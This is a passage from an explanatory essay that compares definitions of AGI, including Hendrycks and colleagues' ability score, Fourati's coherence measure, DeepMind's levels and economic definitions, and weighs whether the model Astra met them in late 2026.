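Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who took up the term AGI when the wider field dismissed the idea, has used Astra and says it does only what he could do himself, but faster. For the tasks he gives it, that would satisfy the behavioural definition, and also the efficiency definition if the resource is time. He still thinks Astra lacks a creative spark. Few of the definitions mention creativity, though the Lovelace Test comes close.

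Before Huang made his claim, Marcus and Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition and several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. This is a fair criticism of the ten tasks, but nobody has published a score showing that Astra meets Hendrycks and colleagues' easier definition either.

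### How weights change a broad score

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 colleagues, gives a score instead of a yes or no. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model of human abilities on which most major IQ tests are based. Each ability is worth 10%, and an AI that scores 100% is AGI. The table shows the share of the available marks that each model earned. The last column shows a hypothetical model that has improved at everything, yet still stores new memories badly.

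| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% | 90% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% | 90% |
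| Speed | 30% | 30% | 80% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | **82%** |

In August 2026 the definition's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so Astra had no official score when Brockman and Huang spoke.

The next table uses a hypothetical pass mark of 80% and applies three rules to the same profiles: an average, a minimum and an economic weighting. The economic weighting gives memory storage more weight when paid work depends on it more, and splits the rest equally among the other nine abilities.

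| Rule | Weight on memory storage | GPT-5 | Invented model | Does the invented model pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10% | 57% | 82% | Yes |
| Minimum | Only the weakest ability counts | 0% | 20% | No |
| Economic: one-off assignments | 0% | 63% | 89% | Yes |
| Economic: long-running jobs | 30% | 44% | 68% | No |

The invented model passes if memory storage has a weight below about 13%. It would count as AGI in an economy that mostly buys translations and short reports, but not in one that mostly employs people to manage the same clients for years. This illustrates Johnson's objection that the verdict can change because employers start paying for different work, even if the model stays the same.

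Setting real economic weights would require data on what jobs demand. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes work using 18 capabilities, including memory, executive control and social skills, and provides a scale for how much of each a task requires. A forecaster could compare these demands with a model's abilities task by task and add up the wages for the tasks it can do. This would avoid using a single set of weights for the whole economy, though the total would still depend on wages.

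Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. They warn that a model could score 90% overall and still have a form of "amnesia" because it scored nothing for memory storage, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. Their own pass mark is 100%, and a model can average 100% only by scoring 100% on every ability, so judging by the average or by the minimum gives the same result. The choice of rule matters to anyone who uses a lower pass mark, or who reads 57% as more than halfway to AGI.

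Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the second of these. If s_1 to s_n are the scores for n abilities, a family of averages runs between the two extremes:

AGI_p = ((s_1^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p).

This is the ordinary average when p = 1, and the weakest abilities count for more as p falls. It becomes the geometric mean at p = 0 and approaches the lowest ability score at very low values of p. Fourati used a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the current figure. That total falls to 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and zero at p = −1. His own measure averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1 and gives GPT-5 a score of 24%.

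The 16% depends heavily on one score. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaced GPT-5's zero for memory storage with 0.0001%. Using 1% instead would raise the result to 39%, although nobody could tell the two scores apart in a test. Raising memory storage to 30% would add three points to the ordinary average and lift the geometric mean to about 55%.

Fourati found some support in the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%, closer to 24% than to 58%. That match now looks like a coincidence, because Astra scored 95% on the same puzzles, and a score that high on Fourati's measure would require almost equal ability at everything.

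#### Whether notes count as memory

Astra's score for memory storage would depend on whether the test judges its behaviour or its inner workings. In OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes and search its earlier work after filling its context window, the text it can consider at one time. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a model stores memories in its weights or in a scratchpad is a detail. He cares about whether the system can learn from its user and adapt.

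Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds of this kind "capability contortions". They argue that using very long context windows in place of long-term memory is expensive and fails on work that takes weeks. But their proposed tests are behavioural, such as whether the AI can recall the name of a person it met yesterday or a grocery list mentioned earlier. A model with good notes could pass both, and so might earn marks for an ability that, on a stricter reading of the paper, it does not have. Block raised a similar objection to behavioural tests with his imagined table of every possible conversation, though keeping notes is a much more sensible way to remember a name.

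#### DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's framework classifies a system as narrow or general, then separately rates its performance against that of skilled people. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* gives the main levels, which cover a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and self-evaluation. "Competent AGI" beats the median skilled person at these tasks, "expert AGI" beats 90% of skilled people, and "superintelligent AI" beats everyone. Below these is "emerging AGI", where DeepMind placed the language models of the time. Todd reports that a 2025 update still found no competent AGI.

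Agüera y Arcas and DeepMind both regard early language models as general but weak, so they can agree about the facts. He calls such models AGI without qualification, while *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that DeepMind's "competent" level matches most earlier uses of the term. Summaries of DeepMind's framework also differ. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes it as placing current systems at no level of genuine AGI.

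DeepMind's standard is harder to meet than it may look because it compares a model with skilled people. Todd points out that employers hire specialists, not people chosen at random. A model could know more law than a well-educated adult, as Hendrycks and colleagues require, and still be worse than the median lawyer. DeepMind's levels also have a form of the weighting problem, because someone has to decide how many weak areas a "wide range" allows. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales would allow very few. He told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

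### The verdicts

| Definition | Breadth | Efficiency condition | Evidence in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's test | Typed conversation | None | AGI Society lists evidence from earlier GPT models, none from Astra | Probably met |
| Agüera y Arcas | An open-ended range of requests, at any standard | None | Language models already handle tasks nobody trained them for | Met |
| DeepMind's competent AGI | A wide range of non-physical tasks | None | Excellent mathematics, uneven professional work, no comparison with skilled people across the range | Undecided |
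| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten cognitive abilities | Speed, as one of the ten | GPT-5 scored 57%; Astra has no published score | Unmet when last scored |
| ARC Prize | Every skill that people can learn | No more experience than a person needs | Astra used fewer moves than the median player, but only on one set of games | Undecided |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | None stated | No model met the standard for an employee on Epoch AI's real tasks | Unmet |
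| LEAP | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | Five times human cost | As above | Unmet |
| HLMI | Every task | Cheaper than human workers | Machines cannot yet do every task | Unmet |
| Bach | General intelligence | Less data and computation than a person | Training takes far more of both | Unmet |

Some of these verdicts are less certain than a one-word answer suggests. OpenAI's charter definition is the hardest to judge because Epoch AI's tasks are a small sample of paid work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* left economic definitions undecided because there was no evidence that AI was replacing labour. "Unmet" seems more accurate for the charter, since a system that outperformed people at most valuable work should be able to pass as an employee in an office that uses AI heavily.

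Current models fail the LEAP and HLMI definitions because they cannot do all the required work, so removing the cost limits from both would not change any verdict. When agents succeed on METR's software tasks, they usually cost far less than a person. The resource that does matter is the experience a system needs to learn, which ARC Prize and Bach both consider. They reach different verdicts because Astra learns a new game in very few moves, but has trained on far more text than anyone could read.

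Brockman and Huang were therefore right by the most permissive definitions and wrong by the most demanding ones. Brockman's claim is easier to defend because he presented it as a personal opinion and admitted that the threshold was blurry. Huang's September post gave no standard. If he still had the $1 billion company in mind, he was using a narrow definition based on profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject such definitions, pointing out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

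### Why the disagreement grew as AI improved

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has said that when a destination is vague, people disagree about it more as they get closer to it, so disagreement about AGI could grow even as evidence accumulates.

For example, suppose AI will meet one definition in 2026 and another in 2036, and forecasters' estimates of the wait can be wrong by half in either direction.

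| Year of forecast | Wait for the first definition | Wait for the second definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 15 to 45 years | 20 to 60 years |
| 2016 | 5 to 15 years | 10 to 30 years |
| 2021 | 2.5 to 7.5 years | 7.5 to 22.5 years |
| 2026 | Already here | 5 to 15 years |

In 1996 the two ranges mostly overlap, so forecasters could use the same word for both events without noticing the difference. By 2021 the ranges barely overlap, because the uncertainty has shrunk while the gap between the definitions has stayed at ten years. In 2026 one person says that AGI is here and another says that it is a decade away, though they may agree on what Astra can do.

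*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* suggests a further reason. Following the philosopher W. B. Gallie, it argues that "intelligence" expresses approval as well as describing something, so evidence about what a model can do will not settle how people use the word. More capable models also raise the stakes, because declaring that AGI has arrived can affect company valuations and regulation.

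Evidence can still change whether a system meets a particular definition. The same paper used sources from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. Low scores in ARC Prize's 2025 contest were part of the reason it did not hold under definitions based on learning new skills. A year later, Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 had made the conclusion about learning new skills much less clear.

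The disagreement should eventually shrink again, because almost everyone would call a system AGI if it did every task better and more cheaply than people, learned from less experience and needed no human help. Irving's point applies most strongly after AI meets the first popular definition and before it meets the last, and late 2026 falls in that period.
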